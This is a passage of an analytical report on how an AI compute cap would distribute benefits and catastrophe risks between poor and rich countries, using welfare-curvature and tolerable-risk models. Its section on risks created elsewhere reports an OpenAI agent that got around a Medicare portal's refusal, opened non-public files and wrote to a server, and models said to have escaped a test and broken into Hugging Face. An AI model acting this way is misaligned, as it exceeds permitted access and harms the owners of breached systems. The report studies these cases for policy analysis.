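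Stronger models are most likely to matter for work that is complex, open-ended or dangerous to get wrong. The World Bank accepts that small models are weakest on complex and open-ended tasks, and wants a much higher standard for tools that screen for disease than for everyday ones. Today's tools mostly help a nurse or teacher who is already there. A model reliable enough to work without a specialist would be worth more in a district with no specialist than in a city with hundreds. The shortage of radiologists, for example, is worst in low- and lower-middle-income countries. This is a good reason to doubt the IMF's assumption that countries better prepared for AI will gain more from it.

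It is harder to tell how much a delay would hurt people whose languages AI handles poorly. Even the largest models do far worse in African languages than in English or French, partly because developers have so little digital text to train on. The World Bank proposes adapting models to each language, which requires data and money more than a huge training run. But a stronger general model might learn a language from less text, which would help speakers of languages that no company expects to profit from serving.

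#### New medicines

Medicines for diseases that mainly affect poor people, such as sleeping sickness, may be the largest gain that depends on stronger models. Drug companies have little reason to look for them, because the patients can't pay much. If AI made research far cheaper, a charity or a public laboratory might be able to do work that now requires a large company. The more ambitious growth forecasts also assume faster scientific discovery. None of the trials above provides evidence on whether this will happen, or whether it would require a model above the cap.

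The MIRI draft's medical exemption might allow a specialised model that predicts how molecules behave, but probably not a general-purpose model that could plan experiments and interpret the results. Promising molecules must also be tested on people, and the World Bank warns that a company using AI to discover medicines may lack the capacity to do this. In that case, there would be a backlog of untested candidates, and new medicines would be delayed by less time than the models.

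As a made-up example, suppose a cap delays stronger models by three years, and those models could lead to a medicine that saves 50,000 lives a year. If the medicine depends entirely on those models, the delay leads to 150,000 deaths. If there is only a one-in-five chance that it does, the expected loss is 30,000 lives. These deaths would barely change GDP estimates, because the people affected earn so little.

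### Power, internet access and skills

Better models can't help people who can't use them. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of rural schools lacked regular electricity in 2024 and 68% lacked consistent internet access. About 89% of ten-year-olds there couldn't read and understand a simple text. Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Potential*, list the region's main constraints as weak institutions and a lack of electricity, digital infrastructure and technical skills. They worry less about disruption than about whether countries will adopt AI fast enough.

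Use of existing models is correspondingly uneven. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries used the internet in 2022, so probably around two in every thousand people there had adopted ChatGPT. The World Bank estimates that wider adoption in advanced economies explains about two thirds of their advantage in expected productivity gains.

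Some of this gap is closing quickly. About a fifth of formal firms with 5 to 19 workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand use AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. These firms are better connected than most businesses in poorer countries, where more than half of workers are self-employed, but their use of chatbots suggests that a lack of interest isn't the problem.

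Whether missing infrastructure reduces the cost of a cap depends on why poorer countries adopt late. Suppose that a benefit requires both a new model, which appears in year M, and electricity and other foundations, which a country completes in year C. The benefit then begins in whichever year comes later:

start of benefit = max(M, C)

If a model would appear in year 2 without a cap and in year 5 with one, a rich country that is ready to use it in year 1 loses three years of use. A poorer country that is ready in year 4 loses one year. Another that is ready in year 6 loses nothing, because the model is already available by the time its power lines are built. In this example, the cap least affects the countries with the worst infrastructure.

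If the lag instead starts when a model is released, a three-year delay in release delays adoption by three years, however late the country already was. A ministry may, for example, adopt each model four years after its release because it waits for other countries to test it, for the price to fall or for someone to translate it. Both kinds of lag surely exist, since rural electrification doesn't depend on when a model is released, but translation and testing can't start until there is a model to work on.

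Better models may also reduce the need for the foundations. Ask Viamo Anything, a service the World Bank describes, answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, so people can use it without a smartphone or the ability to read. It uses a large model in a data centre. If future models understood more languages and needed less skill to use, a cap could delay services that work despite bad infrastructure, and poorer countries would lose more than in the simple calculation.

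### The cost of a three-year delay

Suppose that AI would raise income by 5% over ten years in a poor country where income is $1,500 a head, and by 10% in a rich country where it is $60,000. These inputs are illustrative. Once the full gain has arrived, it lasts. A cap now postpones everything by three years, so people reach each stage of the improvement three years later than they would have. Added up over time, the loss is:

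loss per head = gain × years of delay × income per head

The poor country loses 3 × 5%, or 15% of one year's income ($225 per person), and the rich country loses 3 × 10%, or 30% ($18,000 per person). This calculation leaves out discounting and other sources of growth. It also overstates the loss in both countries, because it assumes that none of the gain from AI arrives until the cap loosens.

With the same incomes and the same delay, the published estimates give a wide range.

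| Source of the gains | Gain, poor / rich | Loss per head, poor | Loss per head, rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 5% / 10% | $225 | $18,000 |
| Cerutti and colleagues, low case | 0.9% / 1.8% | $41 | $3,240 |
| Cerutti and colleagues, high case | 2.7% / 5.4% | $122 | $9,720 |
| World Bank, optimistic scenario | 8% / 26% | about $360 | about $47,500 |

The IMF rows use the low-income group and the United States. The World Bank row uses averages for all developing and all advanced economies, so it's probably too favorable for a country as poor as this one.

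A fixed cap that started 27 times too low would remain too strict for three years if algorithms kept improving threefold each year. If the treaty's research restrictions slowed that improvement to a factor of 1.5 each year, the same cap would stay too strict for about eight years, and the illustrative losses would rise to roughly $610 and $48,800. A poor country therefore has a strong interest in how much a treaty restricts research on algorithms, even if it has no AI researchers.

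Delaying stronger models would postpone their harms as well as their benefits. One large online freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. Other studies find that AI increases outsourcing or has no measurable effect on it. If stronger models threaten call centres and back offices, a cap would give India and the Philippines more time to adjust. Workers in those industries might welcome the delay, even if it left the average citizen poorer.

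If the IMF is right that AI widens the income gap between countries, a strict cap would also slow that widening. People in the poor country would be $225 worse off and people in the rich one $18,000 worse off. The smaller gap wouldn't raise incomes in the poor country, though some may regard it as a benefit in itself.

### Weighing the losses by income

Losing $225 matters more to someone who lives on $1,500 a year than to someone who lives on $60,000. Economists express this with a number, here written γ and called curvature, that says how fast the value of extra income falls as a person gets richer. The value of one extra dollar is proportional to:

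1 / (income)^γ

At γ = 0, a dollar is worth the same to everyone. At γ = 1, people who lose the same percentage of their income suffer equally, so a dollar is worth 40 times as much to the poorer person in this example. At γ = 2, it's worth 1,600 times as much. For fairly small losses, a person's loss of welfare is the number of dollars they lose multiplied by what a dollar is worth to them.

| γ | Value of a dollar, poor relative to rich | Welfare loss per head, poor relative to rich |
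|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/80 |
| 1 | 40 | 1/2 |
| 1.5 | 253 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 20 |

The rich country loses twice as much welfare per head as the poor country if γ = 1, but the poor country loses 20 times as much as the rich one if γ = 2. Economists commonly use values between 1 and 2, so people who agree on all the facts about AI could still reasonably disagree about which country loses more.

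The losses are equal at a value of γ that depends on the ratio of the gains and the ratio of the incomes:

break-even γ = 1 + ln(rich gain / poor gain) / ln(rich income / poor income)

In the example, this is 1 + ln 2 / ln 40, or about 1.19. The IMF's figures give the same result because they have the same two-to-one ratio. The World Bank's optimistic scenario gives about 1.33. If γ is 1.5, then, a delay hurts the average person in the poor country more under any of these estimates.

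More than four fifths of the world's people live in low- and middle-income countries. If their percentage loss were half that of people in rich countries, they would together lose at least twice as much welfare at γ = 1, even though each person would lose less. But China accounts for part of that total, and most of the others live in middle-income countries with far more than $1,500 a head, so the total is a poor measure of what the poorest would lose.

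The calculation still assumes that both countries depend equally on models above the cap. If the poor country could get 80% of its gain from existing and small models, but the rich one only half, the losses would fall to $45 and $9,000. The break-even γ would rise to about 1.44, making it harder to argue that the poor country suffers more. But the poor country might depend more on stronger models, because it has so few doctors and engineers to supervise weaker ones. If half of its gain needed stronger models, compared with a quarter of the rich country's, each would lose 7.5% of a year's income, and the poor country would suffer more at any γ above 1. The World Bank's emphasis on small AI supports the first pair of numbers and the shortage of specialists supports the second, but neither is a measurement of how much each country depends on stronger models.

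## Is the risk of an AI catastrophe shared equally between countries?

Every country shares the risk that an overly lax cap leads to human extinction, because extinction would kill everyone and no amount of money would help. People who say that every country shares the risk of a lax cap usually have extinction in mind.

In a catastrophe that most people survive, however, how many die and how much the rest lose depends on incomes, hospitals, food reserves and whether the government still functions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review written by more than 100 experts, covers dangers of both kinds. It warns that risks may affect countries differently because their AI adoption, infrastructure and institutions differ. Most of the evidence about these differences comes from disasters unrelated to AI.

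### An engineered pandemic

AI could help someone design or produce a dangerous pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. An attacker would still need equipment, materials and practical skill, and experts disagree about how much those barriers protect against an attack. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, an international group of experts has warned that better models are reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse.

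A new pathogen could reach any country, but COVID-19 did not kill at the same rate everywhere. In *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) estimated that there were 14.83 million more deaths in 2020 and 2021 than expected without the pandemic. More than half of these excess deaths were in lower-middle-income countries.

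People aged 60 or over accounted for about four fifths of the excess deaths. The table gives their annual deaths per 100,000, from *COVID-19 Mortality and Progress Toward Vaccinating Older Adults* (Wong, Brooks and colleagues, 2023). The last column shows how many older people in the median country had completed a first course of vaccine by the end of 2022.

| Country income | Reported COVID-19 deaths | Estimated excess deaths | Older people vaccinated |
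|---|---|---|---|
| High | 183 | 308 | 90% |
| Upper-middle | 89 | 423 | 70% |
| Lower-middle | 24 | 1,039 | 73% |
| Low | 1 | 752 | 33% |

By excess-death estimates, an older person in a lower-middle-income country was more than three times as likely to die in the COVID-19 pandemic as one in a high-income country. Reported deaths make rich countries look worst hit, largely because poorer ones tested less and kept less complete records. *Causes and costs of global COVID-19 vaccine inequity* attributes poorer countries' higher death rates among infected people of the same age partly to worse access to good health care.

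Across all ages, low-income countries had about half the excess death rate of high-income ones. *COVID-19 lessons to protect populations against future pandemics* gives 0.64 million excess deaths in low-income countries and 2.16 million in high-income ones. With populations of roughly 0.7 billion and 1.2 billion, that is about 90 and 180 deaths per 100,000 over the two years. Low-income countries did better because they had few old people, and the disease mostly killed the old. An engineered pathogen that killed children or young adults would remove that protection, and these countries' hospitals would be just as weak.

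Income doesn't explain the whole pattern either. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*, which pools data from 79 countries, finds higher death rates in upper-middle-income countries than in lower-middle-income ones, though the ranges overlap widely. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* puts the annual rate at 270 per 100,000 in central and eastern Europe and central Asia, 199 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 90 in high-income countries, and 24 in East and Southeast Asia and Oceania. Deaths in Peru roughly doubled, while Mongolia, a poorer country, had fewer deaths than expected.

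These estimates are also least reliable for poorer countries, where they matter most. Msemburi and colleagues had monthly national death counts for only 100 of 194 countries, and for only 6 of the 47 in the World Health Organization's Africa region. They filled most of the gaps with a statistical model that uses whether a country is high-income as an input, so the model may have produced some of the income gradient. India alone accounts for 4.74 million of the estimated deaths (plausible range 3.31 to 6.45 million), or about three fifths of the lower-middle-income total.

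#### Who got vaccines first

High-income countries vaccinated 75–80% of their people in the first year of distribution, while low-income countries vaccinated less than 10%, according to *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* models how this gap affected 20 low- and lower-middle-income countries during the first months of vaccination. If they had vaccinated people as fast as some rich countries did, they could have avoided between 54% and 94% of their COVID-19 deaths. If they had received the same number of doses, but as early as rich countries did, they could have avoided between 6% and 50%.

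The larger figures assume that clinics could have given the injections that quickly, which is doubtful in many of these countries. Wong and colleagues report that there was enough vaccine for every country by late 2021. Yet only 25% of people in low-income countries had received at least one dose by October 2022, according to *The impact of delayed access to COVID-19 vaccines*. In an engineered pandemic, a poor country could therefore face one delay in getting the vaccine and another in giving it to people.

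### Large cyberattacks

A cyberattack does the most damage where people depend on computers, so poor countries can be hurt less than rich ones. A village that uses cash, paper records and a hand pump would hardly notice if the banks' computers failed, while a rich country could lose its hospital records, payment systems and electricity on the same day.

But the protection is incomplete. A poorer country may depend on a single mobile-money service or port, with a small security team and no backup. The village may also need fuel and fertiliser that arrive through that port. The protection also shrinks as AI tools spread, and the countries that gain most from them may also become the most exposed to attack. For example, a clinic that comes to rely on a model in a distant data centre can lose access to it.

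AI is already useful to cyberattackers. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that can carry out a task with little supervision) found 77% of the weaknesses that organisers had planted in real software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix weaknesses, but a government with few engineers will probably do so late. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, warns that dangerous capabilities will be impossible to contain once they spread.

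The Safety Report, which used evidence published before December 2025, identified no real attack that AI had carried out alone from start to finish. That finding is now out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Indian columnist MK (2026) in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*. None of this evidence breaks down losses by country income, so the argument that poorer countries have less to lose rests on how little they use computers.

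### Loss of control over AI systems

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this would require systems that are able to undermine human control, tend to do so, and work in settings that allow it. Some experts think this could cause human extinction. Others think AI will never become capable enough, or that monitoring would catch the problem first.

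In a less extreme case, a country's exposure would depend on how much work it had handed to AI. Countries that used AI to run factories, power grids and government offices would probably suffer first, while a country that used little AI could keep its farms and clinics running for a time. But it would have almost no control over the response. If the frontier states shut down data centres to contain an AI system, banks and phone networks in other countries might stop working too.

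No past event closely resembles an AI catastrophe, but models of nuclear war are a partial substitute because they describe a disaster that begins in a few powerful countries and starves people elsewhere. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight for years, and crops would fail. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The United States and Russia have fewer than 500 million people combined, so more than 4.5 billion of those deaths would be in other countries.

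These totals don't show which of the other countries would lose most. Poor households already spend much of their income on food, and poor governments would struggle to outbid rich ones for the remaining supply. Subsistence farmers depend less on trade, but reduced sunlight would hurt their crops too. Rich food-producing countries would also suffer. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* assumes, based on Xia and colleagues' work, that New Zealand's crop yields fall to 92% of normal in one scenario and to 39% in another. (The text pairs the smaller loss with the larger amount of soot, presumably by mistake.) New Zealand normally exports much of its food, so it could lose a large part of its harvest before its own people went hungry.

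Researchers dispute the modelling. Reisner and colleagues expect less soot to reach the upper atmosphere, and so a milder famine. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* notes that there are no empirical data on how severe a nuclear winter would be, and that its effects on trade and industry are very uncertain. An AI catastrophe also might not damage harvests. The comparison is most useful for a disaster that cuts countries off from imported food, fuel or fertiliser.

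### Risks created in other countries

Non-frontier states have little influence over how carefully frontier developers test their models or when they release them. If a developer publishes a dangerous open-weight model, nobody can recall it, and a pathogen or malicious program made with its help could cross any border. Under the MIRI draft, either frontier state could veto a lower cap, no matter how many other countries wanted one. Whether non-frontier states should have to consent is a question of fairness, but they would bear the risk either way.

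#### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows on a small scale how this can happen. In a June 2026 test, OpenAI had an AI agent answer questions about public medical spending. The agent requested information from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. When the portal denied the request, the agent got around the restriction and opened non-public files, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. It also wrote files to an internal server.

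An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal on 18 June, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

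The known damage was minor. The portal held aggregated statistics, and neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had seen patient records. TechRadar said the agent might also have breached three other government systems, but officials told BOL News that it had used only public information there.

The incident is better evidence about countries' control over AI than about the risk of catastrophe. An American company ran the test, Australia's systems missed the breach, and the government learned of it only because the company reported it 84 days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports delays in Canberra too. Still, Australia's prime minister could complain directly to OpenAI's chief executive and the country's cyber-security agency could help investigate, whereas a poorer country might have neither that access nor that expertise.

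#### Are they only bystanders?

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that some countries in the Global South could do a lot to prevent an AI catastrophe. The term usually means poorer countries, but the paper also includes Singapore. Some of these countries have data centres where companies might train dangerous models. Some have many of the workers who rate models' answers during training, or developers who could adapt open-weight models into riskier ones. Their governments could regulate these activities.

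They can also influence treaties. Abungu and colleagues point to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mainly developing countries that pushed for changes at reviews of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Developing countries also helped write into the UN climate convention the principle that rich and poor countries have different responsibilities. These are good precedents for bargaining over a cap, though they apply only if the powerful countries want an agreement.

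The argument about data centres is more out of date. Abungu and colleagues used 10 megawatts as the minimum size of a data centre that could train the most capable models. A site that size could power perhaps 7,000 H100 chips, which would have about 1% of the computing power of Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle. They also thought India was unlikely to be banned from buying the best chips, but the US diffusion rule would have limited how many it could buy.

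A strict cap would strengthen their argument further. At the chip speed assumed in the MIRI draft, 7,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two days. Any country with one medium-sized data centre could then host a forbidden training run, so the frontier states would need its cooperation to enforce the cap.

Even so, a country that can affect the risk isn't necessarily safe from it. Abungu and colleagues' main examples are India, Singapore and Brazil, and they acknowledge that African countries are behind. In the 2023 ranking of national AI capacity they cite, South Africa came 55th, Nigeria 60th and Kenya last, at 62nd. The countries with the weakest health systems mostly lack this kind of influence.

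### How much of the risk is shared

How equally countries share the risk depends on how much of it is a risk of extinction. Suppose a cap leaves a probability *e* of extinction and a separate probability *s* of a catastrophe that most of the world survives. If that second catastrophe would kill a share *m* of a country's people, then for the average resident:

chance of being killed = e + s × m

The value of *e* is the same in every country, but *m* varies. In the made-up examples below, *s* is 5% and a survivable catastrophe kills people in the poor country at three times the rate in the rich one. That difference is close to the one for older people between lower-middle-income and high-income countries during COVID-19.

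| Chance of extinction (e) | Share killed if survivable (m), rich / poor | Chance of being killed, rich | Chance of being killed, poor | Poor relative to rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% / 3% | 1.05% | 1.15% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 1% / 3% | 0.15% | 0.25% | 1.7 |
| 0 | 1% / 3% | 0.05% | 0.15% | 3 |
| 1% | 20% / 60% | 2% | 4% | 2 |

Countries share the risk roughly equally in the first row, where extinction accounts for nearly all of the danger. The risk is unequal in the third row, which is closer to the view of someone who dismisses extinction but worries about pandemics. In the last row, the risk of extinction is substantial, but the total is still unequal because the survivable catastrophe is so deadly.

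A catastrophe could also harm the rich country more. A cyberattack might kill more people there because its hospitals and water systems depend on computers, and a disease like COVID-19 might kill relatively few people in a poor country with a very young population. An overly lax cap would be most likely to hit poor countries hardest if it led to a pandemic that killed people of all ages, or to a long breakdown in trade.

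Survivors would lose income as well. If a catastrophe cut everyone's income by 20%, a person on $1,500 a year would lose $300 and a person on $60,000 would lose $12,000. With a curvature of 1 they would lose equal amounts of welfare, but with a curvature of 2 the poorer person would lose 40 times as much. Anyone who uses high curvature to argue that a strict cap would hurt the poor most has to use the same curvature when assessing the damage from a lax cap.

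## Would a poorer country rationally accept more risk than a rich one?

A country's tolerable risk is the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept in return for a given gain. If poorer countries had a higher tolerable risk, they might reasonably want a laxer cap than rich countries do, even if everyone agreed on how dangerous AI was. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) concludes that, other things equal, poor people should want superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) sooner than well-off people do. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones expects people in the poorest countries to be more willing to gamble their lives for much higher living standards.

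Neither was writing about a compute cap, and both weigh AI's benefits against extinction rather than catastrophes that most people would survive. Whether their conclusion applies to countries depends on how much each country would gain and how highly its people value staying alive relative to consumption.

### Risky surgery

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Everyone now alive will die anyway, mostly from illness and ageing, and superintelligence might find cures for both. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be 1 / 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence would immediately kill everyone with probability x, a launch raises life expectancy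 when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%. The limit is so high because the assumed gain is so large. If the new medicine added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33%. It would rise to 67% if life also became twice as good.

Few people would stake their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years, so Bostrom also tries a version in which extra years matter less to someone who already expects many. With a curvature of 0.26, taken from health economics, the simple condition puts the highest acceptable risk at about 93%. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström says this is still far more than most people would accept. He guesses that the average person, offered a life of 1,000 years, would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030. Neither he nor Bostrom has survey evidence. Bostrom's model calculates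 what would be good for people, which may differ from what they want.

Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% very long lives. Most people would find the second launch monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should find the first one worse, because the second leaves survivors who could have children.

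A launch that meets the condition raises life expectancy, but that isn't enough to make it acceptable. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't, on its own, support any particular policy. So nobody should treat 97% as a country's tolerable risk.

### The old, the sick and the poor

A launch can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Waiting lowers the risk, but some people die before the benefits arrive. In Bostrom's basic model of this trade-off, the best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to:

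risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, someone with 40 years left to live should want a launch once the risk falls to 19%. The threshold is 32% for someone with 20 years left and 13% for someone with 60.

Bostrom gives two reasons why poor people should be in more of a hurry. Their lives are harder now, so they have less to lose and more to gain, and they tend to die sooner. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in remaining years is smaller because poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom finds that their youth doesn't close it. A narrow gap makes little difference, though. If people had 38 years left on average in a poor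 country and 42 in a rich one, the formula would give 19.4% for the poor country and 17.9% for the rich one.

Bostrom then considers giving extra weight to the welfare of the worst-off (prioritarianism). This favours an earlier launch, since the poor have less to lose and the old and sick may not live to see a later one. But the result depends on who counts as badly off. Suppose about seventy years make a full life and later years add little. Young people then have the most at stake, because an early launch might stop them from reaching seventy, and the best launch date is much later. A poor country with a very young population would then have a strong interest in waiting. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks extra years after seventy seem less valuable mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could cure.

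What matters more for countries is whether their people would get the medicine at all. Bostrom accepts that citizens of the country leading AI development might gain more than others, but leaves this outside the scope of his paper. His 1,400 years effectively assume that everyone benefits. If only a share *a* of a country's people got the medicine and the rest still had 40 years left, the limit would become:

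highest acceptable x = 1 − 40 / (1,400a + 40(1 − a))

If *a* is 10%, the limit is 77%. If *a* is 1%, the limit is 25%, and a country that got nothing should accept no risk. A delay matters much less than exclusion. If the medicine took 20 years to arrive but then reached everyone, the limit would still be about 95%. During COVID-19, low-income countries vaccinated less than a tenth of their people in the first year, but vaccines kept arriving. Bostrom's argument applies to poor countries only if rejuvenation medicine would eventually reach them too.

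### Jones's planner

Jones asks how long an imaginary planner, who wants to maximise everyone's total welfare, should use AI that speeds up growth but might end the world. Each extra year of use raises consumption by a proportion g and causes extinction with probability δ. The planner should continue until:

v(c) = g / δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Formally, v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c). The term u(c) is the welfare of living for a year with consumption c, on a scale where death is zero, and u′(c) is the welfare that one more dollar adds. Dividing by u′(c) turns the welfare of being alive into dollars, and dividing by c expresses those dollars in years of consumption. In the United States, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6.

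This value rises with income when curvature is 1 or more. An extra dollar adds less to a rich person's welfare than to a poor person's, so a rich person would give up more dollars, and a larger share of consumption, to stay alive. Curvature also determines how much risk the planner should accept. The table's assumptions are that AI raises consumption by 10% a year, that the risk is 1% a year, and that the planner starts from American consumption.

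| Curvature (γ) | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead, the planner should never start, because g/δ is 5, which is less than the 6 that a year of American life is already worth. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

A country should stop using the AI once its consumption reaches a certain level, so a poorer country would use it for longer. At a yearly risk of 2%, the United States should not start, but a country with a quarter of American consumption should use the AI for almost 4 years if γ is 1, running a total risk of 7%. If γ is 2, it should continue for about 12 years, and the total risk rises to 22%.

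In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-time risk taken when people adopt AI. At a curvature of 2, raising growth from 2% to 10% a year justifies a risk of at most 4.9%. Even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1%, because welfare at that curvature has an upper limit. If AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%, the tolerable risk for faster growth rises to 29%. Longer lives justify more risk than higher consumption because extra years don't lose value the way extra dollars do.

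*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similarly cautious result. The planner in its model may prefer to do without AI that could replace all human labour if the extinction risk cannot be reduced to zero. The result reverses only if welfare can grow without limit. Since the paper builds on the same kind of welfare function, its agreement mostly confirms how much the conclusion depends on that function.

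### Doubling consumption in two countries

A simple example shows what this implies for two countries. Let c be 1 in a rich country with American consumption of $40,000 a head, and 0.25 in a poorer one with $10,000. With a curvature of 2, and v equal to 6 in the rich country, Jones's welfare function is:

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

If AI multiplies consumption by G, a country should accept an extinction risk p when (1 − p) × u(Gc) is greater than u(c). Its tolerable risk is therefore:

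tolerable risk = 1 − u(c) / u(Gc)

Suppose AI doubles consumption in both countries. The rich country's welfare rises from 6 to 6.5, so it should accept a risk of up to 7.7%. The poorer country's welfare rises from 3 to 5, so it should accept a risk of up to 40%. If the rich country's consumption still doubled, the poorer country would accept less risk than the rich one only if its own consumption rose by less than about 6.7%.

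Most of this difference disappears when the curvature is 1, which makes the welfare function u(c) = 6 + ln c. The rich country would then accept a risk of up to 10.4% to double c, and the poorer one up to 13.1%.

The 40% figure deserves little trust, because the first function gives implausible results at low incomes. Below about $11,400 a head, it values a year of life at less than a year's consumption. Jones, following the economist Sherwin Rosen, notes that this can't be right, since a person has to be alive to consume anything. Below about $5,700, the function implies that life is worse than death, so people should welcome extinction. Many countries fall in that range, including any with an average income of $1,500. The second function gives more sensible results. For a country with consumption of $1,500 a head, it puts the tolerable risk for a doubling at about 20%.

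### What people pay for safety

Economists have tried to measure how the value of staying alive changes with income, mostly by using the value of a statistical life (VSL). This is the amount people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of that reduction. An American who would pay $940 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk has a VSL of $9.4 million. The term is unfortunate, because VSL reflects how much money people can spare, not what their lives are worth.

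In dollars, the value of a statistical life differs greatly between rich and poor countries. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* gives averages of $107,000 for low-income countries, $420,000 for lower-middle-income ones, $1.2 million for upper-middle-income ones and $6.4 million for high-income ones. *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses broader groups. It gives about $1 million for low- and middle-income countries and $7.1 million to $8.5 million for OECD members and other high-income countries.

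However, tolerable risk depends on the ratio of the VSL to income, because AI's benefits in dollars also rise with income. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, put the American VSL at about 160 times income per head. In the usable studies from poorer countries, the ratio was mostly between 40 and 107. Scaling Jones's American v of 6 in proportion gives about 1.5 to 4 for these countries.

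The usual summary of such evidence is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL changes when income changes by 1%. If it equals 1, the VSL stays in proportion to income and v is the same everywhere. If it is above 1, v is lower in poorer countries, so they should tolerate more risk for the same proportional gain. The table applies several elasticities to the two countries above. Its last column shows how much the poorer country's consumption would have to rise for it to accept as much risk as a rich country would accept for a doubling of its own.

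| Elasticity | Equivalent curvature | Tolerable risk, rich country doubles | Tolerable risk, poorer country doubles | Gain the poorer country needs to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.83 | 10.9% | 10.9% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 1 | 10.4% | 13.1% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 1.26 | 9.5% | 17.4% | 39% |
| 2.5 | 2 | 7.7% | 40% | 6.7% |

Most of the evidence favours the first three rows. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* uses an elasticity of 1 and suggests also testing 1.5 for low- and middle-income countries. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* finds an elasticity just above 1 outside the United States. Robinson and colleagues compare 15 estimates from poorer countries with the American figure and get elasticities from 1.1 to 2.6, averaging 1.5. A curvature of 2 is therefore near the upper end of what these studies support, at least as a description of how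 people in different countries value their lives.

On the same evidence, smaller gains could easily reverse the order. For a small gain, tolerable risk is roughly the percentage gain divided by v. In the IMF's high case, AI adds 5.4% to American GDP and 3.0% to that of the emerging economies that include India. Americans should then accept a risk of about 0.9%. The emerging economies should accept more than that only if their VSL is less than about 90 times income per head. In the studies, that multiple ranges from 40 to 107, which gives a tolerable risk of 0.8% to 2%. On these figures, it isn't clear which country should accept more risk, but neither should accept much.

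Robinson and colleagues' review includes no direct measurements from the poorest countries. They found only 26 suitable studies, in 15 countries that are all now middle- or high-income. They set aside almost half of the estimates because the ratio of VSL to income was implausibly high or low, and they counted anything above the American ratio as too high. This seems reasonable for estimating a VSL, but it rules out in advance that people in poorer countries value safety more, relative to their incomes, than Americans do. Even among the studies they kept, they saw no clear relationship between the VSL and income.

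These studies also concern tiny risks, often around 1 in 10,000. The American in the example would pay $940 to avoid a risk of that size, but couldn't pay a thousand times as much to avoid a 10% chance of dying. The models above extrapolate from people's choices about small risks to gambles nobody has faced. People in the review's surveys were asked what they would pay to become safer, whereas under a laxer cap they would have to accept a new danger in return for a benefit. People often demand more to accept a danger than they would pay to remove it, for reasons that aren't well understood.

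### Children and future growth

Extinction would also destroy the future that a country could have had without AI, and some poorer countries expect a good one. Jones's second model allows for this. If AI brought infinite consumption but no fall in death rates, the tolerable risk would be:

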